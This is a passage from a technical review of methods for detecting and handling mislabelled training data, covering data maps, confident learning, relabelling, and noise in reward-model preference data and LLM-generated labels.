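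Wrong labels may not be the whole explanation. On hard examples, the usual patterns point to the wrong answer, so a model trained mostly on them can learn the reverse of those patterns, even when the labels are correct. Differences from the 2020 experiments probably also matter. The follow-up used a much smaller model, does not describe retuning it for each subset, and does not report variation between runs. Its "out-of-distribution" tests are SNLI's own held-out sets, so it does not test whether ambiguous examples help on outside data.

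Selecting hard examples is more clearly useful once the data are clean. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) describes a translation system that has to use prescribed terms. The team passed all its training sentences through the same quality checks, then varied the share of hard ones while keeping the total number of sentences fixed. The share of terms translated correctly rose from 78.7% with no hard sentences to 89.9% with only hard ones, and making a quarter of the sentences hard was enough for 71% of that gain. A random sample did nearly as well, 1.3 points lower, because the medical corpus was already rich in hard sentences.

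Training on a hard subset usually compares less favourably with training on the full dataset than with training on an easy subset of the same size. In *Text2Cypher* (2025), a model that turns questions into database queries did better when trained on a hard subset of 16,173 examples than on a random subset of the same size, but it did best when trained on the full set of about 40,000.

### Removing suspected errors

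Removing flagged examples has rarely changed results much when a dataset had few errors. Swayamdipta and colleagues retrained on WinoGrande without the examples their detector had flagged and saw no large difference, which they attribute to the small amount of noise in the dataset.

Talukdar, Dagar and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamic based data filtering may not work for NLP datasets*, removed examples by area under the margin. To find a cut-off, they moved some training examples into an invented extra class, where their labels were wrong by definition, and measured their margins. The usual cut-off, the 99th percentile of these margins, consistently made the models worse. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, the gentlest filter they report (the 1st percentile) raised accuracy from 87.91% to 88.02%, a gain smaller than the spread between runs (0.25 to 0.79 points). Stronger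 filters changed nothing or lowered accuracy slightly.

Comparing a model trained on filtered data with one trained on the full dataset mixes the effect of which examples were removed with the effect of having fewer examples. The usual control is to remove the same number of examples at random and train again. If the filtered model outperforms this control, the filter removed less useful examples than random removal did. If it still does worse than the model trained on the full dataset, the removed examples were less useful than average but still worth keeping.

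Shevchenko and Bruches ran that control in May 2026 on their three Russian datasets of forum messages, acceptability sentences (RuCoLA) and inference pairs (TERRa). They compared data-map filtering with confident learning and trained a Russian version of BERT on the remaining examples. The table shows macro F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores, with the change from the unfiltered dataset in brackets.

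| Dataset | Training examples | Unfiltered | Data-map filter | Random removal of as many | Confident learning | Random removal of as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum messages | 49,123 | 0.9353 | 0.9260 (−0.0093) | 0.9237 | 0.9320 (−0.0033) | 0.9325 |
| RuCoLA | 8,524 | 0.6635 | 0.6438 (−0.0197) | 0.6297 | 0.6262 (−0.0373) | 0.6096 |
| TERRa | 2,337 | 0.6444 | 0.6441 (−0.0003) | 0.5851 | 0.6578 (+0.0134) | 0.5230 |

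Training on data filtered with data maps never beat training on the unfiltered dataset, though it beat random removal each time. Confident learning improved on the unfiltered dataset only on TERRa, the smallest. On the forum messages, confident learning scored 0.0005 below random removal, although according to the abstract both methods beat random removal on all three datasets. That gap equals about three of the roughly 6,000 test messages, so the two effectively tied.

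Each figure comes from one seed, and the TERRa results look unstable. Removing 11% of the examples at random lowered the score by 0.059, and removing 35% brought the model close to guessing. These drops may be due as much to an unlucky run as to the missing data, and an unlucky control run makes a filter look better than it is. The TERRa test set has about 290 pairs, so the gain of 0.0134 is about four more correct answers.

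Confident learning flagged 829 examples in TERRa, 35.5% of the training set. Shevchenko and Bruches take this as a sign of heavy label noise, but it could be explained more simply by the model's own errors. A two-class model with a score of 0.64 gets roughly 35% of its answers wrong, so its predictions would differ from about that many labels even if every label were right. Shevchenko and Bruches acknowledge that some flags may be false, and nobody checked any of them by hand.

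Their data-map filter removed many examples that a reviewer would not suspect. On the forum messages, it removed examples with a confidence below 0.94. If the model gave an example's label a probability of 0.4 after the first epoch and 0.99 after each of the other nine, the example's confidence would be 0.93, so the filter would remove it even though the model had learned it by the second epoch. The filter removed 4,558 forum messages, but only 633 were hard-to-learn by the researchers' borders. Most of the removed messages must therefore have come from the ambiguous region, which supplied the most useful examples in the 2020 experiments.

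Removal helps much more when a large share of the labels is wrong. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, tested 22 combinations of image network and noisy labels, with roughly 5% to 60% of the labels wrong. Their detector computes how an example's loss would change the trained network's weights and keeps only the proportions of these changes. It compares this pattern with the average pattern of each class, first under the given label and then under the closest other class, and flags the example if the other class fits better.

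Retraining without the flagged examples raised accuracy in all 22 cases, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number of examples at random changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points. The four cases with 60% random noise gained 28 to 47 points each, so the other 18 gained about 5 to 7 points on average. On clean labels, filtering and retraining changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points. In the eleven cases where Li and colleagues also tried confident learning, it did about as well (90.3% against 90.2%).

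These gains are probably larger than most users would see. The researchers trained for 40 epochs, well past the point where test accuracy peaked, so that the network would memorise the wrong labels. Stopping earlier would have recovered some of the lost accuracy without any filtering.

### Why a correct flag may not raise accuracy

Scattered label errors lower a network's accuracy only slightly, because the correct labels of similar examples outweigh them. In one run by Talukdar and colleagues, flipping 20% of the SST-2 labels lowered accuracy to 85.4%, about 2.5 points below the usual result. If the drop is roughly proportional to the number of flips, mislabelling 1% of the examples lowers accuracy by a little over 0.1 points. Even a perfect filter could then improve accuracy by only that much, which is less than the difference between two ordinary training runs.

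Filters also discard correct examples, and these tend to be rare ones. CoLA, the English grammaticality dataset, has a dozen sentences about a boy playing the piano that use nearly the same words. Talukdar and colleagues found that the model had learned to predict "acceptable" for the whole group. All seven sentences labelled "unacceptable" had negative margins, whether the label was right or the researchers had flipped it. Removing them would take away the examples that show which wordings are ungrammatical. In the Russian study, 94% of the sentences that the data-map filter removed from RuCoLA came from the rarer, unacceptable class, as did 82% of those that confident learning removed. Macro F1 gives both classes equal weight, so removing many examples of the rarer class lowers the score a lot.

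Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, studied a table of 870,514 apps. An app is labelled "removed" if it disappeared from the store between two observations, even if its developer withdrew it voluntarily, so the labels don't reliably show which apps broke the rules. The researchers ran three detectors, none of them a data map, and retrained an ensemble of decision trees without the flagged apps. The model's AUC fell in every case.

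| Apps removed from the 609,359 in the training set | Number removed | Change in AUC from 0.7908 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by all three detectors | 5,288 | −0.0009 |
| Unusual for their class | 30,430 | −0.0026 |
| Most similar apps have the other label | 162,690 | −0.0056 |
| A simple classifier predicts the other label | 185,451 | −0.0227 |
| Flagged by any detector | 275,254 | −0.0218 |

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues conclude that the first group is too small to matter and that the larger ones contain the difficult cases the model needs. They did not try random removal, but the third and fourth rows involve similar numbers of apps and the loss is four times as large in the fourth, so the choice of apps clearly mattered.

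To check whether the flagged labels were wrong, they trained a model only on apps that all three detectors flagged. Its AUC was 0.25, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and they interpreted this as a sign of systematic mislabelling. The test is partly circular, because one of the detectors selects apps whose features point to the opposite label, and a model trained on such apps will learn a reversed rule even if every label is right. Virus scanners provide better evidence. The flagged apps were only 0.43 times as common among the removed apps that two scanning tools most firmly identified as malicious as they were among removed apps in general.

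Dobles Montalvan and colleagues also point out that the test labels came from the same process as the training labels. A model that predicts the correct label loses measured accuracy wherever the test label is wrong, which can hide a real improvement.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* shows how strong this effect can be in a dataset of scanned documents. People reviewed all 400,000 labels, corrected some, including 1,166 in the test set, and discarded the pages whose labels they could not settle. LayoutLMv3, a leading document model trained on the original labels, predicted the old, wrong label for 76% of the 1,166 corrected test pages and the new label for 16%. Scored against the original test labels, those wrong predictions counted as correct.

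Retraining on the corrected labels added 2.2 to 2.8 points on the corrected test set. On 1,002 documents from other sources, the models that use only the page image gained 10 to 15.7 points, and LayoutLMv3 rose from 83.7% to 97.2%. Almost all of LayoutLMv3's gain came from handwritten pages. Testing only on data from the same source can therefore greatly underestimate the benefit of cleaning. An automatic filter would have produced little of this gain, because confident learning found at most 23% of the wrong test labels. The human review took seven annotators about two years.

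Nahum and colleagues found a related effect when they corrected test labels for factual consistency. The AUC of a model trained on the original labels fell from 0.84 to 0.80, while that of GPT-4, which had not been trained on those labels for the task, rose from 0.81 to 0.93. Part of GPT-4's gain comes from the procedure. The experts reviewed only labels that disagreed with the predictions of a group of language models including GPT-4, so corrections could only move labels towards the models' predictions.

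### Relabelling and weighting

Instead of removing a flagged example, a user can change its label or give it less weight. The effect of each choice depends on the detector's precision. For example, a detector might flag 500 examples in a two-class dataset of 10,000, of which 600 are mislabelled. The table shows how many wrong labels remain if 40% or 80% of the flags are right.

| Treatment of the 500 flagged examples | Wrong labels left at 40% precision | Wrong labels left at 80% precision |
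|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 600 of 10,000 | 600 of 10,000 |
| Remove them | 400 of 9,500 | 200 of 9,500 |
| Flip every label automatically | 700 of 10,000 | 300 of 10,000 |
| Have a person relabel them without mistakes | 400 of 10,000 | 200 of 10,000 |

Automatically flipping flagged labels fixes one label for each correct flag and adds one error for each false flag, so with two classes it reduces errors only if more than half of the flags are correct. Removing flagged examples never adds errors but discards correctly labelled ones, 300 of them in the first column. At 80% precision, flipping leaves slightly more errors than removal but keeps 400 repaired examples, which are often informative.

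Nahum and colleagues tested this trade-off with five seeds per setting. They flagged training labels that the group of language models contradicted, and either removed or flipped them. Both treatments helped more as the researchers limited the flags to labels that the models contradicted with high confidence. At high confidence, flipping beat removal, and the best gains in AUC reached 4%. When they treated random examples instead, flipping did more harm than removal. They think flipping flagged labels did better because it kept the training set at full size and because these datasets have many errors.

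Other results fit this pattern. With 40% of the SST-2 labels flipped, Talukdar and colleagues reached 84.3% accuracy by removing examples suspected of being mislabelled and 86.0% by flipping their labels back, compared with 82.7% for no treatment. At 20% noise, the two treatments did equally well. These SST-2 results come from single runs. On the Google Play data, flipping the labels of the apps that all three detectors had flagged changed the AUC by less than 0.001.

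With more than two classes, correctly flagging a label as wrong does not identify the right one. Li and colleagues' detector proposed the true class for a median of 73% of the wrong labels, and for only 39% in the worst case. Li and colleagues removed the flagged examples and did not test retraining on the proposed labels.

*A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) describes a way to choose the new label that takes account of how annotators go wrong. It combines two estimates by Bayes' rule:

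probability that a class is the true one ∝ (probability of the class, given the text) × (probability of the given label, if that class is true)

Suppose a news story is labelled "business", but a model gives technology a probability of 0.55 and business 0.45. The model's prediction alone would change the label to technology. If annotators label 10% of technology stories and 90% of business stories "business", multiplying the model's probabilities by these rates gives 0.055 for technology and 0.405 for business, so the label stays. On a noisy version of AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic, a simple classifier scored 71.2% with the original labels and 75.5% with labels corrected this way. Two other correction methods reached 73.1% and 73.4%.

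Relabelling by people has limits too. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that it can miss errors or introduce new ones, and cannot fix errors the detector did not find.

Weighting reduces a suspect example's influence without removing it. Each example's loss is multiplied by a number, so a weight of 0.5 halves its contribution to the loss and a weight of 0 removes it. Drawing some examples more often during training has a similar effect. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) tested this on 128 million pairs of pictures and captions. The model being trained scored each new batch of 12.8 million pairs, and the training program then drew the best-scoring 30% twice as often as the rest, which gave them about 46% of the draws. This worked better than treating all pairs equally or training only on the selected pairs. The result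 shows the value of keeping doubtful data at a lower weight, but because the pairs have captions instead of class labels, it doesn't show how well such weights handle annotation errors.

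## Preference data and labels written by language models

A label in ImageNet or SNLI names a category, and a person usually helped choose it. Much of the labelled data that now trains language models instead records which of two answers a person preferred, or comes from other language models. Researchers have tried versions of the same checks on both kinds of data, but they have seldom had people re-examine the flagged labels.

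### Preference labels and reward models

To turn a language model into a useful assistant, developers have it write two answers to the same question, and an annotator picks the better one. This choice is called a preference label. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, a network that scores any answer. The score, called a reward, should be higher the more people would like the answer. Developers then train the language model to write answers with high rewards, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

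The Bradley–Terry model links rewards to choices:

probability of the given preference = σ(reward of the chosen answer − reward of the rejected answer)

where σ is the S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training uses the usual cross-entropy loss.

A data map therefore needs no new definitions. Suppose the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, measured after each of five epochs, is −1.0, −0.4, 0.2, 1.1 and 2.3. The probabilities of the given preference are 0.27, 0.40, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.91, so the pair has a confidence of 0.58 and a variability of 0.23. Like example D, the pair could have a wrong label that the model memorised late, or its two answers could be close in quality.

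Close calls are common in preference data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites two agreement rates from earlier projects. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of pairs, and OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another on about 73%. These are not error rates, because people can also disagree when two answers are equally good. Two people would agree on 63% of pairs if every pair had a clearly better answer and each person independently picked the worse one 24.5% of the time. They would also agree on 63% if nobody made a mistake but 74% of the pairs had equally good answers and each person chose between them at random.

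### Scoring pairs by the votes of ten models

Wang and colleagues wanted to sort such pairs into wrong, ambiguous and normal ones. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. For each pair, they computed the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score under each model. The average difference is the pair's preference strength, and the standard deviation measures how much the models disagree. Their main dataset was HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of preferences between answers, based on helpfulness or harmlessness.

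| Question in the pair | Mean lead | Standard deviation | Probability at the mean lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | 0.0027 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| The home address of a singer | 9.16 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

In the last pair, the annotator preferred a refusal to an answer that gave the address. In the running pair, both answers just ask what kind of running or programme the person wants.

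These two statistics resemble confidence and variability, but they are calculated from the outputs of ten finished models, whereas a data map uses one model's predictions over the epochs. If all ten models had memorised a wrong label, their average would not reveal it. About 25% of the HH-RLHF training pairs still had a negative mean after training, so the models had not memorised every label. The spread shows how much the random order of the data matters, like the differences between seeds in the WinoGrande test, but it doesn't show when a model learned the pair.

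The third difference is the scale, because a lead has no upper limit and so the dome disappears. When Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs by mean lead, the standard deviation was lowest in the middle and rose towards both ends, the reverse of a data map. Converting the leads to probabilities shows why. For the running pair, a typical model's probability lies between about 0.45 and 0.55. For the address pair, it is above 0.999 in nearly every model, even though the leads vary more. A pair that stayed as evenly balanced as the running pair throughout training would sit at the middle of a data map's left edge.

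To check the scores, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a validation set and compared its choices with the original labels in groups of 500 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the labels in the group with the lowest preference strength, 54.4% in the group with strength near zero and 95.6% in the highest group. GPT-4 was a reasonable judge in 2024, though Wang and colleagues call it imperfect. These results are consistent with the lowest group containing mostly wrong labels and the middle group containing mostly pairs where neither response is clearly better.

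They then divided the training set into ten equal parts by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each part.

- The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set.
- The next two tenths produced models that got about 50% right, the same as guessing.
- The other six tenths produced useful models, but the tenth with the strongest preferences was not the best of them. Its training loss fell quickly to zero while its validation loss rose, and the researchers think that the model learned surface patterns.

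When they reversed the labels in the lowest two tenths and retrained, the models clearly improved. For ambiguous pairs they recommend label smoothing, which replaces the targets 1 and 0 with values such as 0.9 and 0.1 so that the model does not become too certain.

A model trained only on pairs that contradict the usual pattern learns the reverse pattern, as in the Google Play test, so the harm done by the weakest 20% does not prove that their labels are wrong. The GPT-4 comparison is better evidence that they are. The accuracy gain from flipping the labels is also partly circular, because GPT-4 had cleaned the validation set that the researchers used for their analysis.

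Flipping these labels amounts to a form of self-distillation, because each label contradicts the ensemble's average and flipping it gives the ensemble's hard prediction. The method shares the main weakness of label averaging, which is that it overrides minority views as readily as mistakes. As in any two-class task, flipping helps only if more than half of the flips are right. If GPT-4's choices are correct, about 84% of flips would be right in the lowest validation group, but only 46% near zero.

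### How much random flipping a reward model tolerates

A reward model can learn even when many of its labels are wrong, if the errors are random. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of pairs from four public datasets, then trained reward models of three sizes. The table gives the share of its best accuracy that each model kept when they swapped 30% of the pairs.

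| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million weights | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues describe performance as unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are flipped. The results in the table are worse than this description suggests, especially because guessing already scores 50%. If a model's best accuracy were 65%, keeping 95% of it would mean 62%, a loss of about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 78.9% would mean 51%, hardly better than guessing.

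Their explanation for the tolerance is that flips make the model less certain without reversing its choices. If a share q of people would prefer answer A and annotators' records are flipped at random at rate p, the share of labels that favour A becomes

p + (1 − 2p) × q

With q = 0.9 and p = 0.3, this is 0.66. A model that learns this frequency still ranks A first, so its accuracy does not change. The probabilities predicted by all three model sizes moved towards 0.5 as Shen and colleagues flipped more labels.

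By the same arithmetic, flipped labels are harder to detect when there are more of them. Without flips, the model gives a label that favours A a probability of 0.9 and a label that favours B 0.1. At 30% flips, these become 0.66 and 0.34, so the gap between normal and suspect labels shrinks from 0.8 to 0.32. Probabilities moved towards 0.5 fastest on HH-RLHF and LMSYS. Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF had more noise to begin with, but many near-ties would have the same effect, and they also found that the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair are often very similar.

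More recent figures come from *Beyond Binary Preferences* (March 2026). Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators also rate how much better one answer is than the other, on seven levels from −3 to +3. They replaced a share of the labels with random draws from the seven levels and tested the resulting reward models on two standard benchmarks. A random draw reverses a preference only three times in seven, so the second column below gives an estimate of the share of reversed labels, ignoring pairs that were originally ties.

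| Labels redrawn at random | Preferences reversed | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

With about 32% of preferences reversed, the model kept 86% of the RewardBench accuracy it had with clean labels, in line with the 2024 figures for 30% flips. At 25%, performance matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but fell by four points on RewardBench, although the paper says that it matches the baseline overall. Individual scores are noisy. Accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench was 61.9% with half of the labels redrawn and 72.4% with three quarters redrawn.

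Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted labels by one level, up or down with equal chance. Even when they shifted every label, RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%, slightly above the baseline. This noise, which they call systematic, differs from the patterned errors that detectors miss, because its direction is random and a one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into the opposite preference. Neither experiment tested patterned errors such as those of an annotator who always prefers the longer answer.

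Theory suggests that near-ties matter less than their number implies. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, proved an upper bound on the true reward lost by always choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward. The bound depends on the model's squared error and on how often people clearly favour the best answer. With no assumption about clarity, it is proportional to the cube root of the squared error, but it approaches the squared error itself as preferences become perfectly clear. For a squared error of 0.001, and ignoring constants, the bound is 0.1 in the first case and approaches 0.001 in the second. A reward model can therefore be somewhat wrong about every answer and still choose well if people clearly prefer the best answers.

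### Estimates of noise in public preference data

The highest published estimates of label noise come from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (May 2026). Pan, Yang and colleagues ran Cleanlab, which implements confident learning, on five public datasets and divided the number of flagged labels by the total.

| Dataset | Who wrote the labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
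| SHP (replies on Reddit) | people | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | a language model | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety of answers) | people and a language model | 1.4% |

Nobody checked the flagged labels by hand, so each percentage measures only how often a label contradicts a model's confident prediction. The label may be wrong, the model may be wrong, or people may validly disagree about the pair. If two people agree on only 63% of HH-RLHF pairs, even an excellent model will contradict many labels that their annotators would defend.

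The figures for HH-RLHF and SHP may also reflect the researchers' use of point-wise reward models, which judge one answer at a time instead of a pair. The 321,600 samples listed for HH-RLHF are twice the number of pairs in its training set, so it seems that each answer was labelled separately as chosen or rejected. That label depends on the other answer in the pair, which is not in the model's input. A good answer can be labelled rejected, or a poor one chosen, because of the answer it was paired with, so many of the flagged labels would be correct. The ensemble of Wang and colleagues, which did compare the two answers, had negative leads on about 25% of HH-RLHF training pairs, but that figure is not a checked error rate either.

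Pan, Yang and colleagues say that complex or ambiguous prompts elicit more disagreement and that preference noise therefore depends on the item. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Annotators in the VariErr data mostly stood by their labels on ambiguous items, so if preference disagreement is concentrated on hard prompts, much of it may be valid.

The paper introduces SelectiveRM, a training method that leaves out suspect labels. It compares each label with the model's scores for answers of similar meaning and ignores the labels that fit worst. The share it ignores equals Cleanlab's noise estimate. The researchers flipped about 20% of the labels in the three datasets that Cleanlab had found cleanest. With SelectiveRM, the reward model explained 30.8% of the variation in the true HelpSteer scores, compared with 8.7% with ordinary training and 27.5% with the best of 15 earlier methods.

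The researchers did not test the method on HH-RLHF or SHP, the datasets with the highest estimated noise. On HH-RLHF, its rule would leave out about 125,000 labels that no person has reviewed. The researchers acknowledge that the method could fail if the noise resembles the regular patterns in clean data.

### Errors inherited from a labelling model

In the Cleanlab table, the two datasets with labels from language models are among the three that look cleanest. Those labels may be accurate, but a language model can also make the same mistake on every item of a certain kind. A model trained on its labels would then learn the same mistake, so Cleanlab would not flag it.

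Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (August 2026) show in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* how closely a trained model can follow its labeller. Named entity recognition means finding names in a text and giving each a type, such as person or organisation. The researchers used large language models to label the training texts of four datasets, then trained a smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa, on those labels. The table gives F1 on test texts with expert labels.

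| Dataset | Large model labels the test texts itself | Small model trained on the large model's labels | Small model trained on expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| NoiseBench (news) | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikigold (Wikipedia) | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

The small model scored within three points of the large one on every dataset, and 9 to 17 points below the score reachable with expert labels. Training usually corrects some errors when they are randomly scattered, as it did in the MNIST runs, but here it corrected very little.

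The researchers then checked how often the small model's test errors fell where the large model had also made an error. This was true of 78.9% of missed names, 81.1% of names with partly wrong boundaries, 63.4% of invented names and 55.1% of names with the wrong type. The small model had not seen labels for these test texts, so it cannot have memorised the errors and had instead learned what kinds of name to overlook.

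Part of the overlap must come from names that are hard for any model. The study does not report how often a small model trained on expert labels makes errors in the same places, which would show how large that part is. The gap in F1 between the last two columns is better evidence that the labels themselves made the model worse.

The errors also depend on the prompt. With one prompt, half of gpt-oss-120b's errors on the news dataset were wrong types. With a simpler prompt, 43% were invented names, the largest group. Comparing two sets of labels from different prompts or models should therefore expose some errors that look normal within either set, but it will miss any that both sets share.

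### Data maps of machine-written data

In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (September 2026), Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares drew data maps for datasets in which language models had written both the texts and the labels. They used six open models with 4 to 27 billion weights and compared the results with human datasets for four tasks: sentiment, emotions, parts of speech and sentence structure.

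Some of these tasks attach several labels to one text, so the researchers averaged the labels' probabilities in each epoch before computing confidence and variability. Averaging can hide a single error. In a sentence of 20 words, if the model gives 19 labels a probability of 0.98 and one wrong label 0.05, the average is 0.93. For the part-of-speech and sentence-structure tasks, they also mapped each word separately, which avoids the problem.

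For sentiment and parts of speech, the data written by the largest model, Gemma 27B, gave a map much like the human one. For emotions, its map had no hard-to-learn examples. Across generators, most of the machine-written sentiment and emotion datasets looked easier than the human data, judged by correctness. The sentence-structure data, by contrast, had no easy-to-learn region. The models often wrote invalid structures, and the researchers had to repair about 28% of them. Asking the generator for ambiguous examples had no consistent effect on the maps.

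The machine-written data looked easy to learn but produced worse classifiers. RoBERTa-large classified 58.1% of the human-written test sentences correctly when trained on the human sentiment data, and between 38.3% and 43.0% when trained on machine-written data, depending on the generator. On emotions, it scored 59.0 with human data and between 26.4 and 40.8 with machine data. Wrong labels are one possible reason, but the machine-written sentences may also differ from the real ones in style and variety. High confidence showed that an example fitted its own dataset, even though that dataset as a whole fitted the real task badly.

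Together, these studies suggest, though none tested it, that a model trained on a language model's labels learns the systematic errors in them as patterns. It would then give the wrong labels a high probability from early in training, which would put those examples in the easy-to-learn region. Consistent errors by human annotators escape detection for the same reason. The problem is probably worse when a single model labels the entire dataset, because its biases affect every label, while the biases of a crowd of annotators vary. A clean-looking data map of machine-labelled data is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right.

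No published study seems to have ranked machine-written labels by data-map confidence and then compared the ranking with expert labels. The closest experiment, by Merdjanovska and colleagues, used ten noisy versions of the news dataset, some labelled by language models and others by crowd workers or automatic rules. Expert labels let them identify exactly which labels to ignore during training. Ignoring every wrong label brought F1 close to that of training on clean data. Ignoring a wrong label only while the model's prediction contradicted it also helped, but by less. The difference comes from wrong labels that the model agreed with at some stage of training, which are hard to find by checking its predictions. The researchers likewise note that errors a model memorises easily are hard to identify from confidence scores.

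Their practical method, which cannot use expert labels, recovered much less. It ignores a label when the model predicts a different one with low confidence, and it works best when limited to the most common type of error. With XLM-RoBERTa, the best version for each dataset recovered 1.2 to 1.6 of the 9 to 17 points lost to the labels. Applying one threshold to all types of error usually did worse than ordinary training.

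The missing test would be easy to run, because datasets with both machine and expert labels already exist. A researcher could train one model on the machine labels, rank them by confidence and compute the average precision for each type of error. If the inference is right, missed names would rank near the top and scattered mistakes near the bottom.

Other checks bring in labels from outside the dataset. A group of AI agents labelled the two million videos in SafeWatch for harmful content, and most of the labels had no human review. Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLens*, looked at a random selection and found several wrong labels, though they do not give a rate. They then scored each training video by whether training on it would lower or raise the loss on a separate validation set, and removed videos that raised the loss overall or did not lower it for their own category.

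They kept 48,000 videos, by their count 2.4% of the original data. But only about 6% of SafeWatch is public, so the filter kept roughly 40% of the videos it examined. The researchers did not report how many of the removed videos had wrong labels. In principle, this kind of check can catch a systematic error that a data map would place among the easy examples, if the validation labels do not share it. Here the validation set also came from the makers of SafeWatch, and the researchers assumed that its labels were accurate.
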